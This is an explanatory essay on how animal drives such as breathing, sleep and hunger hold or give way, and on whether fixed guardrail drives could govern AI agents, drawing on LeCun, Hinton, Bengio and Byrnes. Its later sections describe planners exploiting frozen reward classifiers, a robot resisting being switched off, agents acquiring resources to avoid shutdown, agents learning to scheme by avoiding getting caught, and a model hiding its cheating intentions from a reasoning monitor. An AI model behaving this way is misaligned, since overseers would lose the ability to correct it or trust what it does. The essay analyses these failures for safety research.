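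When people hold their breath, they keep the chest still, but the brainstem's breathing rhythm apparently never stops. The heart normally speeds up and slows down slightly with each breath, and Parkes and colleagues found that this pattern continued in ten people who were holding their breath. Towards the end of a breath-hold, the diaphragm starts to contract rhythmically. *The application of breath-holding in sports* divides a breath-hold at this point into an "easy-going" phase and a "struggle" phase, and the length of the struggle phase depends partly on willpower.

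The breaking point of a breath-hold depends on more than a simple threshold for oxygen or carbon dioxide. In 1954, Ward Fowler had eight people hold their breath to the breaking point, then gave them a gas mixture to breathe that worsened the levels of these gases in their blood. After eight breaths of it, they could hold their breath for another 20 seconds, and then do the same again. The movement of breathing had itself brought relief. Signals from the diaphragm may be part of the reason, since numbing the nerves to the diaphragm roughly doubled how long three volunteers could hold their breath.

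The drive to breathe also depends on its sensors. Parkes describes five patients with a rare condition who apparently could not sense oxygen or carbon dioxide in the usual way. They held their breath almost twice as long as healthy people, and the experimenters had to tell four of them to start breathing again.

Trained divers can resist the urge to breathe for longer than most people. Mulder, Löfquist and colleagues (2026), in *Hypoxic blackout in dynamic apnea*, monitored 11 freedivers as they swam 100 metres underwater. One blacked out at the end, when their blood oxygen saturation had fallen to 51 percent from a normal level of about 98, and came round within five seconds with a safety diver's help. Parkes left diving out of his review because putting the face in water triggers a separate reflex, so his conclusion may not apply to diving.

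### Sleep takes over in pieces

Animals fall asleep without deciding to, and it is hard to keep them awake. *Is Sleep Essential?* (Cirelli and Tononi, 2008) reports that animals kept awake for 6 to 24 hours still sleep, usually for 5 to 10 percent of their normal amount. Rats under "total" sleep deprivation sleep at least 10 percent of the time, in short episodes that the experimenters cannot prevent. Dolphins need more and more stimulation to stay awake as the experiment goes on.

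Motivated people can stay awake longer. Randy Gardner did so for 11 days. But a person can seem awake, with open eyes, while the brain slips into *microsleeps*, which *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon* defines as sleep-like activity lasting up to 15 seconds. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* reports 463 microsleeps in 19 of the 34 people who stayed awake overnight, so some people resist sleep much better than others, at least for one night.

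Sleep pressure can switch the planner off, so it doesn't need to change the planner's decision to stay awake. Cirelli and Tononi note reports of exhausted people falling asleep in the most dangerous situations. A lorry driver may have every reason to stay awake, but at 90 km/h the lorry travels 375 metres during a 15-second microsleep.

### Hunger can be refused until death

In 1981, Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland refused food in a campaign to be treated as political prisoners. Melaugh's *The Hunger Strike of 1981* lists ten men who died after 46 to 73 days. Thirteen others survived. Four of their strikes ended when their families intervened, and a fifth man stopped once it was clear that his family would intervene if he lost consciousness. Two more stopped because of medical problems, and the remaining six all stopped on 3 October. Melaugh does not give hunger as the reason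 any of the thirteen stopped.

People can refuse water as well. *Should Terminal Sedation Be Expanded to Individuals Who Choose to Die* cites a review that attributes 0.4 to 1.7 percent of all deaths to voluntarily stopping eating and drinking. According to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a person of normal weight survives two to three months on average without food, but only about a week without fluids. People with medical care and enough body fat can fast much longer. *Traditional and Medical Applications of Fasting* gives the record as 382 days, set by Angus Barbieri, a Scottish man who weighed 207 kg at the start and lost 125 kg.

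Hunger still strongly influences people who resist it. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45, 36 volunteers spent 24 weeks on about half their usual food. Many became preoccupied with eating, and some began collecting cookbooks. Hunger took up much of their attention, but most of them kept to the diet.

Drives often compete. Illescas-Huerta, Ramirez-Lugo and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict Test Battery for Studying the Act of Facing Threats*, trained hungry rats to cross a metal grid for food even when a noise warned them of an electric shock. The rats hesitated more on these trials than on safe ones. A low dose of diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, made them more willing to take the risk but did not change their behaviour when there was no threat. In this case, weakening fear gave hunger more control over what the rats did.

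### What separates the drives that hold

One hypothesis is that a drive holds if it controls the muscles directly, or if it regains control when consciousness fails. It gives way if it is only one influence among several on the planner's decision. The human cases mostly fit:

| Drive | If a person keeps refusing | What the fixed circuits can do without the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | An involuntary breath, usually before blackout | Move the chest and diaphragm |
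| Sleep | Microsleeps, then sleep | Suspend the planner |
| Thirst | Death in about a week | Swallow, but not find water |
| Hunger | Death, typically within two to three months | Swallow, but not find food |

*How four drives respond to sustained refusal.*

Urination fits as well, because people can wait a long time for a toilet but a full bladder eventually empties by reflex.

The mice that learned to ignore the shadow show that direct access to the muscles is not enough to make an instinct hold. Their escape circuit can make them run without the cortex, yet inhibition from elsewhere in the brain suppressed it. One likely difference from holding one's breath is that the shadow passes within seconds, so the inhibition has to work only briefly. A person who stops breathing makes the problem worse every second, and the urge to breathe grows with it. The patients without working chemical sensors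 had the same muscles and much the same breathing circuit as everyone else, but they lacked most of this growing signal.

The hypothesis also doesn't explain why hunger can't take over, although starvation is as deadly as suffocation. A plausible reason is that eating is too complicated. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren studied rats whose brainstems they had disconnected from the rest of the brain. The rats swallowed sugar water that was put in their mouths, and accepted less of it after being fed, but they did not look for food. A brainstem can take a breath because air is normally all around. To make a prisoner on hunger strike eat, it would have to persuade the guards to bring food and then get the food to the mouth, which requires the planner.

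Engineered overrides such as Auto GCAS, which relies on a single standard manoeuvre, have the same limitation. A fixed part can override the planner only if the remedy is simple enough for that part to carry out.

An instinct that regains control also helps only if its response still works in the current situation. Someone who faints while holding their breath on land starts breathing again, but underwater the same automatic breath can draw water into the lungs.

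### Fooling the urge to breathe

A planner can sometimes override even a strong drive by changing the signal that the drive responds to. The urge to breathe depends heavily on carbon dioxide, but people black out when the brain runs short of oxygen. This difference hardly matters normally, because carbon dioxide rises as oxygen falls. Swimmers can break this link by breathing fast and deeply before they go underwater, which removes carbon dioxide but adds little oxygen to the blood, since it is already nearly saturated.

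*The physiology of survival* (Baker, Jones and colleagues, 2025) explains that swimmers who over-breathe before going underwater can lose consciousness before enough carbon dioxide has built up to make them want to breathe. Andrew Baker describes how this nearly killed his son, who over-breathed a little before trying to swim the length of a holiday pool underwater. He stopped moving near the end, and his father found him lifeless at the bottom. He recovered fully after his father and sister gave him chest compressions. Baker and colleagues also cite an estimate that blackouts of this general kind caused 15 of 60 snorkelling deaths in Australia.

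The swimmer can defeat the urge to breathe without resisting it or even meaning to. A stronger urge at a given level of carbon dioxide would help somewhat, but it would not solve the problem that the urge depends on carbon dioxide rather than oxygen.

### Stronger than the real thing

Animals' instincts often rely on cues that are easy to imitate. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on their parent's bill to get food. In experiments that the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen published with Albert Perdeck in 1950, the chicks pecked about a quarter more often at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen called such exaggerated cues *supernormal stimuli*. He also reported that an oystercatcher, a wading bird, would try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own.

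Textbooks later simplified some of Tinbergen's results. In 2009, Carel ten Cate and colleagues re-examined his gull research and found that he had adjusted some of his figures on spot colour to correct for a flaw in the original method. When they repeated the experiment properly, the chicks did prefer red.

A supernormal stimulus works because evolution has only tested a preference on things that animals have encountered. Suppose a bird's eggs weigh between 40 and 50 grams, and larger ones are more likely to hatch. The rule "sit on the largest egg" works well across that range. An upper limit would make no difference as long as no larger eggs exist, so selection wouldn't favor one. A bird that then found a 500-gram egg would sit on it and neglect its own.

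A fixed rule such as an instinct can fail badly even without an adversary. In Western Australia in the early 1980s, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles. No one had designed the bottles to attract beetles, but their colour and dimpled glass resembled the wing cases of females. The males stayed on the bottles, even one that ants were attacking.

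### Cuckoos and their hosts

Cuckoos are adversaries in the evolutionary sense, since selection has favoured the ones that exploit their hosts best. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds such as reed warblers. After hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the warblers raise it until it is several times their size.

Reed warblers decide how much food to bring partly from the area of open mouths in the nest and partly from the rate of begging calls. A lone cuckoo chick shows only one mouth, but its rapid calls sound like a whole brood. In 1998, Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested the effect of these calls by temporarily placing a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about the size of a cuckoo chick, in reed warbler nests. The warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo chick. When the researchers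 played recordings of a cuckoo chick's calls beside the nest, the warblers brought as much food as they would for a cuckoo chick. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

So the cuckoo gets about as much food as a normal brood by using sound to make up for showing fewer open mouths. It does not need a supernormal signal. Chicks of another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, also imitate the mouths, by displaying a patch of yellow skin under each wing when they beg. In 2005, Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda reported that hosts in Japan sometimes tried to put food into these patches, and that painting the patches dark reduced feeding.

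A warbler can recognise a strange egg but not a strange chick, even one far larger than itself. Arnon Lotem suggested an explanation in 1993. A warbler can learn what its own eggs look like from its first clutch, because most of the eggs are its own even if one is a cuckoo's. But a cuckoo chick is soon alone in the nest. If a young warbler's first chick was a cuckoo, the warbler would learn that its chicks look like cuckoos and reject its own offspring every year afterwards. Feeding whatever is in the nest can therefore do better than learning to recognise chicks, even though it lets cuckoos exploit the bird.

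Some hosts have evolved better defences. Many reed warblers throw out eggs that do not match their own. But dunnocks, which lay plain blue eggs, accept speckled cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own, possibly because cuckoos have not been using their nests long enough for a defence to evolve. In Australia, superb fairy-wrens sometimes reject the chick itself. Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Rebecca Kilner reported in 2003 that the fairy-wrens abandoned about 40 percent of nests containing a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick, and all of the nests containing a chick of another cuckoo species that uses their nests less often. The fairy-wrens also abandoned some nests that held a single chick of their own, which suggests that one cue they use is whether a chick is alone in the nest.

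A warbler that cannot recognise a cuckoo chick may be fooled all its life. The instinctive rule for recognising chicks improves only over generations, because birds with better rules leave more offspring. Over the same generations, cuckoos with better imitations also leave more offspring, so a host's defences can be well adapted to past cuckoos and still fail against a new trick.

### People who work against their own drives

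Unlike a warbler, a person can understand a drive and decide to do something about it. The methods people use differ in how much the drive still controls their behavior.

Artificial sweeteners such as saccharin supply a false input, because they activate the tongue's sweet receptors but provide almost no energy. The body also has a sugar sensor in the gut. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues offered mice a choice of sugar water and water with an artificial sweetener. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Nerve cells running from the gut to the brain responded to the sugar and not to the sweetener. Even mice that could not taste sweetness developed the preference. A second, independent check is therefore good protection against a crude imitation, even if it is no more sophisticated than the first.

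Contraception lets people satisfy the drive for sex without its usual result, pregnancy. The body has no check like the one in the gut to make sex less rewarding when no pregnancy follows. Such a check would have been useless for nearly all of human history, because people had few reliable ways to prevent pregnancy.

People can also avoid a reward they have never experienced because they expect to enjoy it too much, as someone might refuse a first dose of heroin. Reward can train the brain only on what a person experiences, so refusing that dose prevents the drug from changing what the person wants. On Byrnes's two-part account of the brain, the thought of becoming an addict is unpleasant now, and this outweighs the attraction of the drug. A simple trial-and-error learner could not do this, because it would have to try the drug to find out how rewarding it was, and by then the drug would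 have begun to change its values.

Some people take medicine to change the consequences of their own future choices. Disulfiram blocks an enzyme needed to process alcohol, so a drink causes flushing, nausea and a pounding heart. The drug adds a penalty for drinking without reducing the desire to drink. A 2014 review by Marilyn Skinner and colleagues found that disulfiram worked better than other treatments in trials where patients knew what they were taking, but had no benefit in blinded trials. This makes sense if disulfiram works mainly by making patients afraid to drink, since patients who think they might be taking it will be afraid even if they are taking a placebo.

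The patient can also stop taking the pills. In an American trial of about 600 men, which Richard Fuller and colleagues published in 1986, only about a fifth took their treatment reliably, and disulfiram did not significantly increase the number who stayed sober. Having someone else watch the patient take each dose seems to help, and it makes the treatment resemble an override whose off switch another person controls.

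Naltrexone weakens the reward instead. It blocks the brain's opioid receptors, which contribute to the pleasure of drinking, and so also blocks the effects of heroin. Its benefit for people with alcohol problems is modest. In a 2023 review, Melissa McPheeters and colleagues estimated that doctors have to treat about 11 people with naltrexone pills to prevent one from returning to heavy drinking. Naltrexone also comes as a monthly injection, so patients can decide once a month, rather than every day, whether to take it.

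Drugs that act on GLP-1 receptors, which quieten hunger cells in mice, have a much larger effect. In a trial of nearly 2,000 adults that John Wilding and colleagues published in 2021, people who took semaglutide lost an average of 14.9 percent of their weight over 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 percent on a placebo. In a follow-up of some participants, those who had taken the drug regained about two-thirds of the lost weight in the year after they stopped, because the drive to eat was still there, as the escape circuit was in the mice.

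Hunger does nothing to stop people from taking these drugs. It responds to signals about energy and food, and a prescription is neither. A person who takes semaglutide to look better or live longer may be acting on other drives, such as fear of illness or a desire for approval. So one part of the substrate may supply the motive for weakening another part, while the planner supplies the method. (Whether an artificial agent would alter its own reward in this way is a separate question, because it need not have competing drives.)

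### Did evolution keep control of human behaviour?

People still pursue much of what their ancestors pursued. They work for food, comfort and status, fall in love, look after children and fear exclusion. Where energy-dense food is cheap, people often eat too much of it, and the World Health Organization estimated that one in eight people worldwide had obesity in 2022. Even elaborate plans often serve old aims. A person who spends ten years training as a surgeon may want money and respect as well as to help people.

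Birth rates suggest the opposite conclusion. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America that rejected contraception, had about ten children per married woman in the first half of the twentieth century. The worldwide average fell from about five children per woman in the 1950s to fewer than two and a half in the 2020s, according to the United Nations. South Korea's average was 0.72 in 2023. At that rate, 100 people, half of them women, would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren.

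Contraception made this decline easier, but it was probably not the main cause. Lant Pritchett calculated in 1994 that differences in how many children women said they wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in birth rates between countries. Birth rates in France began to fall in the eighteenth century, long before the pill. Families chose to have fewer children as more children survived and as schooling, work and the cost of raising a child changed, and they used whatever methods they had.

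Writers on AI disagree about what to conclude from this. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that humans are a warning. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but once people became good enough at planning, they pursued aims that had merely coincided with having descendants in the past. If people wanted as many descendants as possible, men would compete fiercely to donate sperm. Jacob Cannell replied in 2023 that evolution has been remarkably successful by the standard of reproduction, since the human population has grown from a few million 12,000 years ago to more than eight billion now.

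Cannell is right about the population numbers, but they don't show that instincts constrain the planner. Instincts may have influenced the result, but it still depends on what people happen to want. Most of the recent growth came from people preventing deaths, which they wanted to do anyway. Preventing births has become just as easy, and many people want to do that too.

Quintin Pope raised a different objection in 2023. He argued that evolution shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuits rather than training brains to want descendants. Each brain then learned from those rewards during its lifetime. On this view, low birth rates are weak evidence that people have escaped their drives, because no drive's reward depended on the number of descendants. Couples who use contraception, for example, still satisfy their drive for sex.

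This distinction resolves much of the dispute. Drives for food, sex and status still strongly influence what people want, but they are now less closely linked to having children. The substrate may therefore have kept its influence over behavior without continuing to serve its original purpose.

It is harder to decide how much influence the drives have kept. If a woman has one child instead of five because she wants a career, a learned ambition may have overridden her drives, or her drive for status may have won. Similarly, the hunger strikers may have died for a political cause, out of loyalty to their friends, or both. If every motive counts as a drive, the claim that drives control behaviour fits anything people do, so it predicts nothing. The record supports a narrower claim, that drives reliably make some things attractive and others unpleasant but do not determine which plans people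 make in response.

Selection also continues to act on people. Jason Collins and Lionel Page calculated in 2019 that birth rates could rise again, because people from large families tend to have more children and this tendency appears to be partly genetic. If they are right, future generations may have a stronger desire for children for their own sake. But that correction would take many generations, as it does in cuckoo hosts, and people can change their plans again within a single generation.

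## Could hard-wired drives govern an artificial agent?

Evolution needs many generations to adjust an animal's drives, but an engineer could write an artificial agent's drives before switching it on. Yann LeCun proposed doing this while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, and the three now disagree about how to keep very capable machines safe.

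### How LeCun's agent chooses a plan

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent built from separate modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a learned world model predicts how the agent's actions would change it. An actor proposes sequences of actions. A cost module then gives each predicted state a cost, which represents the agent's "discomfort" and is equivalent to negative reward. The agent looks for the plan with the lowest cost.

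The total cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, a hard-wired module that learning can't change. It adds up separate drives, such as avoiding extreme heat, keeping the battery charged and finding people's pain unpleasant. TC is the trainable cost, or *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a kitchen knife to the table, and a child is standing in the way. The actor first proposes walking straight ahead. The world model predicts that the blade will pass close to the child, and the cost module scores that prediction. The actor then tries other plans:

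| Plan | Cost of time | Cost of a blade near a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Walk round the child | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait for the child to leave | 12 | 0 | 12 |

*An illustration of planning by minimising predicted cost.*

The robot takes the first step of the best-scoring plan, looks again and replans. It walks round children without anyone having programmed that behaviour. LeCun argues that writing an objective is simpler than programming each behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can find another way to meet the objective when conditions change.

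The robot can't simulate the whole afternoon, so the critic estimates the costs that lie beyond the simulated steps. To train it, the agent retrieves a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce

(IC(later state) − TC(earlier state))²

LeCun's intrinsic cost resembles the scorecard in Byrnes's account of the brain, where fixed signals also train learned predictors. But LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes counts among the parts that learn.

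### Why LeCun expects the guardrails to hold

The lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describe an agent with a task objective and a set of fixed *guardrail objectives* that apply to every predicted state in a plan. LeCun says that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". He reasons that the agent produces an action only by searching for a plan that scores well on these objectives, so the guardrails factor into every decision.

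He contrasts this with language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 1 percent error rate, a 200-piece answer has a 13 percent chance of being correct. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, and the long machine-checked proofs of 2026 show that it can badly underestimate an AI system. LeCun also has a complaint that doesn't depend on the formula. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that current systems have no concept of how their actions might affect the world. If an agent doesn't predict consequences, it has no predictions to test against a guardrail.

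In August 2025, LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that guardrails "would be the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. His two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. He also wanted many low-level rules, and The Decoder gives his example of not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. In a later debate with the physicist Adam Brown, he compared guardrails to the social inhibitions that people have evolved.

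LeCun's design leaves several ways for an agent to act against a guardrail. In the LinkedIn post, agents pursue objectives "subject to guardrails", which describes a gate. The 2022 paper instead adds the drives together, which makes them a scoring substrate. Suppose the robot estimates a 5 percent chance that the blade will come near the child. The straight path then has an average cost of 4 + 0.05 × 50 = 6.5, so the robot takes it instead of walking round. LeCun's slides also allow planning for the worst case, which would put the cost back at 54. But a worst-case planner can refuse nearly everything, as worst-case shields do.

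A module called the *configurator* also sets the weight of each drive so that the agent can focus on different goals at different times. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train this module among the open questions. If the configurator learns, a learned part of the agent decides how much each unchangeable drive counts and could disable one by setting its weight to zero. Designers could prevent this by fixing the guardrails' weights.

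Habits can also bypass the guardrails. Planning takes a lot of computation, so LeCun's agent can train a quick reactive policy to imitate plans it has already worked out. When this policy acts, the agent uses neither the world model nor the cost module to choose the action. A robot that had practised carrying knives through an empty kitchen might therefore carry one past a child without any guardrail affecting the choice. A separate safety filter on the robot's arm could prevent this if it could detect the child.

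Finally, the guardrails score what the learned parts perceive and predict. An engineer writes a shield's model in advance, but LeCun's intrinsic cost depends on the agent's learned perception and world model. A more capable agent would predict accidents better, so its guardrails would prevent more of them. They would still provide no independent check when its predictions were wrong. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems to solve.

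### Mothers, assistants and predictors

Hinton wants to give machines an instinct to care for people. His example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*). A baby can't outwit its mother, but its crying affects her because she has drives that respond to it.

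LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, but the two differ on obedience. LeCun wants AI systems to submit to people, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he says that people will remain the boss even if those systems are better at solving problems. Hinton has rejected this relationship. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as saying that people can fire an assistant but not their mother. A mother also overrules a child who wants to play with a knife. An agent with both of LeCun's main guardrails would face a conflict whenever someone ordered it to do something harmful, and its designers would have to decide in advance which guardrail takes priority.

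Hinton concedes that he does not know how to build maternal instincts into AI, according to Entrepreneur. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN, in an interview carried by ABC 17 News, that he was framing the problem wrongly. She would rather design AI to preserve people's dignity and ability to make their own decisions.

Bengio would avoid giving the most capable systems any drives. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, but has no goals in the world. It could also supervise an agent by estimating the probability that each action the agent proposed would cause serious harm. A simple rule would then block any action whose probability of harm was above a threshold.

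The world model in LeCun's agent is also a predictor without goals, but LeCun connects it to an actor and a set of drives, which Bengio would leave out. A pure predictor has no reason to escape or to flatter anyone, provided that training has left it without goals. However, a person could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. Bengio's gate isn't a simple substrate, since only the threshold is simple and the predictor has to be capable enough to understand the agent's plans.

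### A score for joy and praise

Byrnes accepts much of LeCun's architecture, which is close to his own picture of the brain. But he argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module. No instrument detects human welfare the way a thermometer detects heat. LeCun suggests drives such as finding praise rewarding and feeling good when nearby people are joyful, but does not explain how the module would recognise either.

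Byrnes therefore fills in the most obvious method. The designers record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame out of 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether the people nearby are joyful, whether the robot is in their company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. The designers combine the ratings into one score, with pain lowering it. They train a neural network to predict this score from any frame, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

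If the first four answers each count +1 and pain counts −1, the scores might look like this:

| Scene | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family dinner | 8 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Vaccinating a frightened child | 9 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Checking a drug trial alone at night | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| People strapped to beds on heroin, thanking the robot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

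*The last row uses the ratings in Byrnes's example. The others are illustrative.*

The worst scene gets the highest score, although every rating in that row is accurate. A learned critic might steer the robot away from buying heroin, much as people refuse a first dose, so Byrnes does not claim that this failure is inevitable. But he guesses that some failure of this general kind is quite likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect the design to prevent it.

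Designers could instead use a better classifier, such as a frozen modern language model, which would describe the heroin scene as horrifying. This answers the example as Byrnes gives it, but it replaces a simple drive with a very large learned network, and the planner would then be searching for that network's mistakes.

### A planner that searches for the classifier's mistakes

Neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence when someone has designed the input to cause an error. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. They found the alteration by calculating how changing each pixel would affect the network's output.

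LeCun's planner can make a very similar calculation. He wants all the modules to be *differentiable*, which means the agent can calculate how a small change in its actions would change the predicted cost, and this makes planning efficient. But if the cost contains a frozen classifier, the same procedure can lead the planner to states that the classifier misjudges. The planner has less freedom than Goodfellow and his colleagues had, because it can't set each pixel separately and must find actions it predicts will produce the misleading state.

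Byrnes gives the example of a robot that likes watching films of happy people because they trigger its joy detector. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain strange textures raise the detector's score far above anything a real person could. The robot can do this without wanting to deceive the detector, because it finds these films extremely pleasant. It may then resist anyone who tries to switch them off.

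The critic adds a separate source of error because it has to judge plans before anyone has tried them. For example, it might learn from thousands of ordinary days in which people smiled when the robot gave them what they asked for, and then have to score a plan to release a new drug into the water supply. Nothing in its experience resembles this plan, so the score is an extrapolation. A planner that considers many unusual plans will tend to choose ones that the critic scores too favourably. Byrnes remarks that such a plan would look like a brilliant solution to the AI, while people would see it as exploiting an error. The intrinsic cost could correct the critic only after the drug had been released.

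LeCun gives a partial answer in his slides, where he says that designers will solve the alignment problem by trial and error, testing systems in sandboxes. He points out that societies already design objectives for people and superhuman entities through lawmaking. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he compared the problem to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation. The agent could not change its cost module, but its designers could still improve it between versions.

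Trial and error should work for failures that show up in tests and that people can survive. A robot that swings its arms too freely will hit a padded dummy, and the designers can then increase the penalty for doing so. The comparison with law also reveals a weakness, because legislatures amend laws and judges interpret them when someone finds a loophole, but a frozen classifier has no equivalent process. Trial and error is weakest for failures that appear only once an agent has abilities or opportunities that the sandbox did not offer.

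LeCun's list of guardrails therefore combines rules that differ widely in how hard they are to enforce. A sensor can measure the distance between a knife and a person well enough to enforce a rule about it. The rules he considers most important, "empathy" and "submission to humans", require a classifier for states of mind and intentions.

### Objections that Byrnes answers

Byrnes also worries about the drives LeCun would include for the robot's own benefit. A robot that dislikes hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply if it thinks people might not recharge it. Similar reasoning applies to pain, and to curiosity if people might give the robot nothing interesting to do. The drives for kindness would then have to outweigh the self-interested ones, and Byrnes sees no strong reason to assume they would. Ordinary people have both kinds of drive, and they sometimes help others and sometimes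 take advantage of them.

Designers could respond by leaving out hunger, pain and curiosity, but Byrnes thinks a capable agent may need curiosity to learn. He adds that useful goals cause the same difficulty, because an agent that badly wants to design a better solar cell also has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

Another reply is that people feel hunger and pain and still make good colleagues, so developers should simply treat their AIs well. Byrnes answers that kindness works on most people because they also have other drives, such as friendship and respect for norms. A sociopath feels hunger, pain and curiosity too, but may return kindness only while doing so is useful.

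Byrnes also considers the defence that LeCun's paper is an early vision that leaves many details for later. He replies that if biologists planned to create a new intelligent species, whether it would care about people would not be just one technical detail among many, and they should stop other work until they had an answer. The analogy is fair for an agent as capable as the one LeCun hopes to build. It's less convincing for early versions, since researchers may need simple agents of this kind to test any answer.

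### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught"

Even a classifier that labels every input correctly could reinforce the wrong behaviour, because its inputs don't cover everything. In 2025 Byrnes introduced the term *behaviourist* for reward functions that depend only on an agent's externally visible actions and their results. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent trained on such rewards will eventually learn to scheme, acting cooperatively while it looks for chances to misbehave unobserved.

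Suppose an agent steals 100 times during training. Its overseers catch 80 of the thefts and give each a reward of −10, while the other 20 bring +5 because the agent keeps what it took. The lesson "stealing is bad" wrongly predicts a negative reward for the 20 uncaught thefts, while "getting caught is bad" fits all 100. Training that fits the rewards more closely will therefore favour the second lesson. A larger penalty would not change this, because it would still apply only to the thefts the overseers catch.

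If the overseers had caught all 100 thefts, both lessons would fit the rewards equally well, and what the agent learned would depend on other things, such as which idea was simpler or which one it already had. This gives critics their best opening, because language models start by learning from human writing, which depicts plenty of honest people, so "don't steal" may be the easier lesson to strengthen. Byrnes partly allows for this by aiming his argument mainly at brain-like agents and extending it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning and not from text. The versions of o3 that increasingly sided with their grader suggest that such training can push a language model in the direction he fears.

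Overseers can also set traps, situations in which the agent appears to be unobserved but isn't. Traps make theft less rewarding and teach the agent to be careful. They stop working once the agent can tell them apart from real opportunities to steal, and a more capable agent is likely to be better at that.

Byrnes's alternative is a reward function that also depends on what the agent is thinking. In his account of the brain, learned predictors respond to a thought before the person acts on it, so someone who considers stealing from a friend may feel ashamed immediately, even if nobody could ever find out. He suggests that people constantly imagine how they look to those they admire, and that imagining their approval feels good in itself. Machine learning already has a simple reward of this general kind in curiosity rewards, which depend on the prediction errors of the agent's own model, something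 an outside observer can't see.

LeCun's design does not exclude rewards of this type, since he notes that the state vectors may contain information about the actions the agent has planned or imagined. But the joy-and-praise classifier gets only camera images, so it would give the same score to a robot helping its owner and to one pretending to help while copying the owner's passwords.

Rewarding a planner based on its thoughts can train it to hide them. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. To avoid this, something must prevent the training from changing how the planner's thoughts look. In Byrnes's theory, the brain has such protection, but nobody has shown how to build it into an artificial agent.

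### How much human kindness proves

Byrnes's main reason for hope is that most people are kind at least some of the time. He thinks the fixed part of the brain supplies the drives behind that kindness, and concludes that suitable drives must be possible in principle.

Many people behave well even when cheating would probably go unpunished. In a study that Alain Cohn and colleagues published in 2019, research assistants handed more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to staff at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. The staff could easily have kept them, but they contacted the owner in about 40 percent of cases when the wallet held no money and in 51 percent when it held some. A purely selfish person would have had more reason to keep a wallet with money in it, so fear of getting caught is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the researchers found little sign that it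 mattered when they tested for it. But about half of the owners never heard anything, so the motives behind such honesty are unreliable.

We can't work out how to build a kind agent just from the fact that people can be kind. Byrnes's sketch of the social circuits is speculative. The same circuit could also produce spite, so an engineer who copied it would have to make sure the agent never came to see people as enemies. Upbringing also matters. A child spends many years among people who teach, praise and punish it, and nobody knows how much of this an artificial agent would need.

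The drives also vary between people. A 2021 review by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that about 1.2 percent of adults meet the criteria for psychopathy on the most widely accepted test, though other tests gave higher figures. Psychopaths typically lack empathy and remorse, but not intelligence. Human brains with the same general design can therefore turn out very differently, and Byrnes expects that an AI's drives would also need careful tuning by experiment. Other people can usually contain a callous minority, but if developers trained one callous agent and made a million copies, all of them would be callous.

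LeCun finds it encouraging that parental instincts extend beyond their original purpose, leading people and many other animals to protect and befriend young or helpless creatures of other species. This supports the idea that a capable being can care for a weaker one. It also shows that evolution did not restrict the instinct to an animal's own young. A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick is another example of misdirected parental care.

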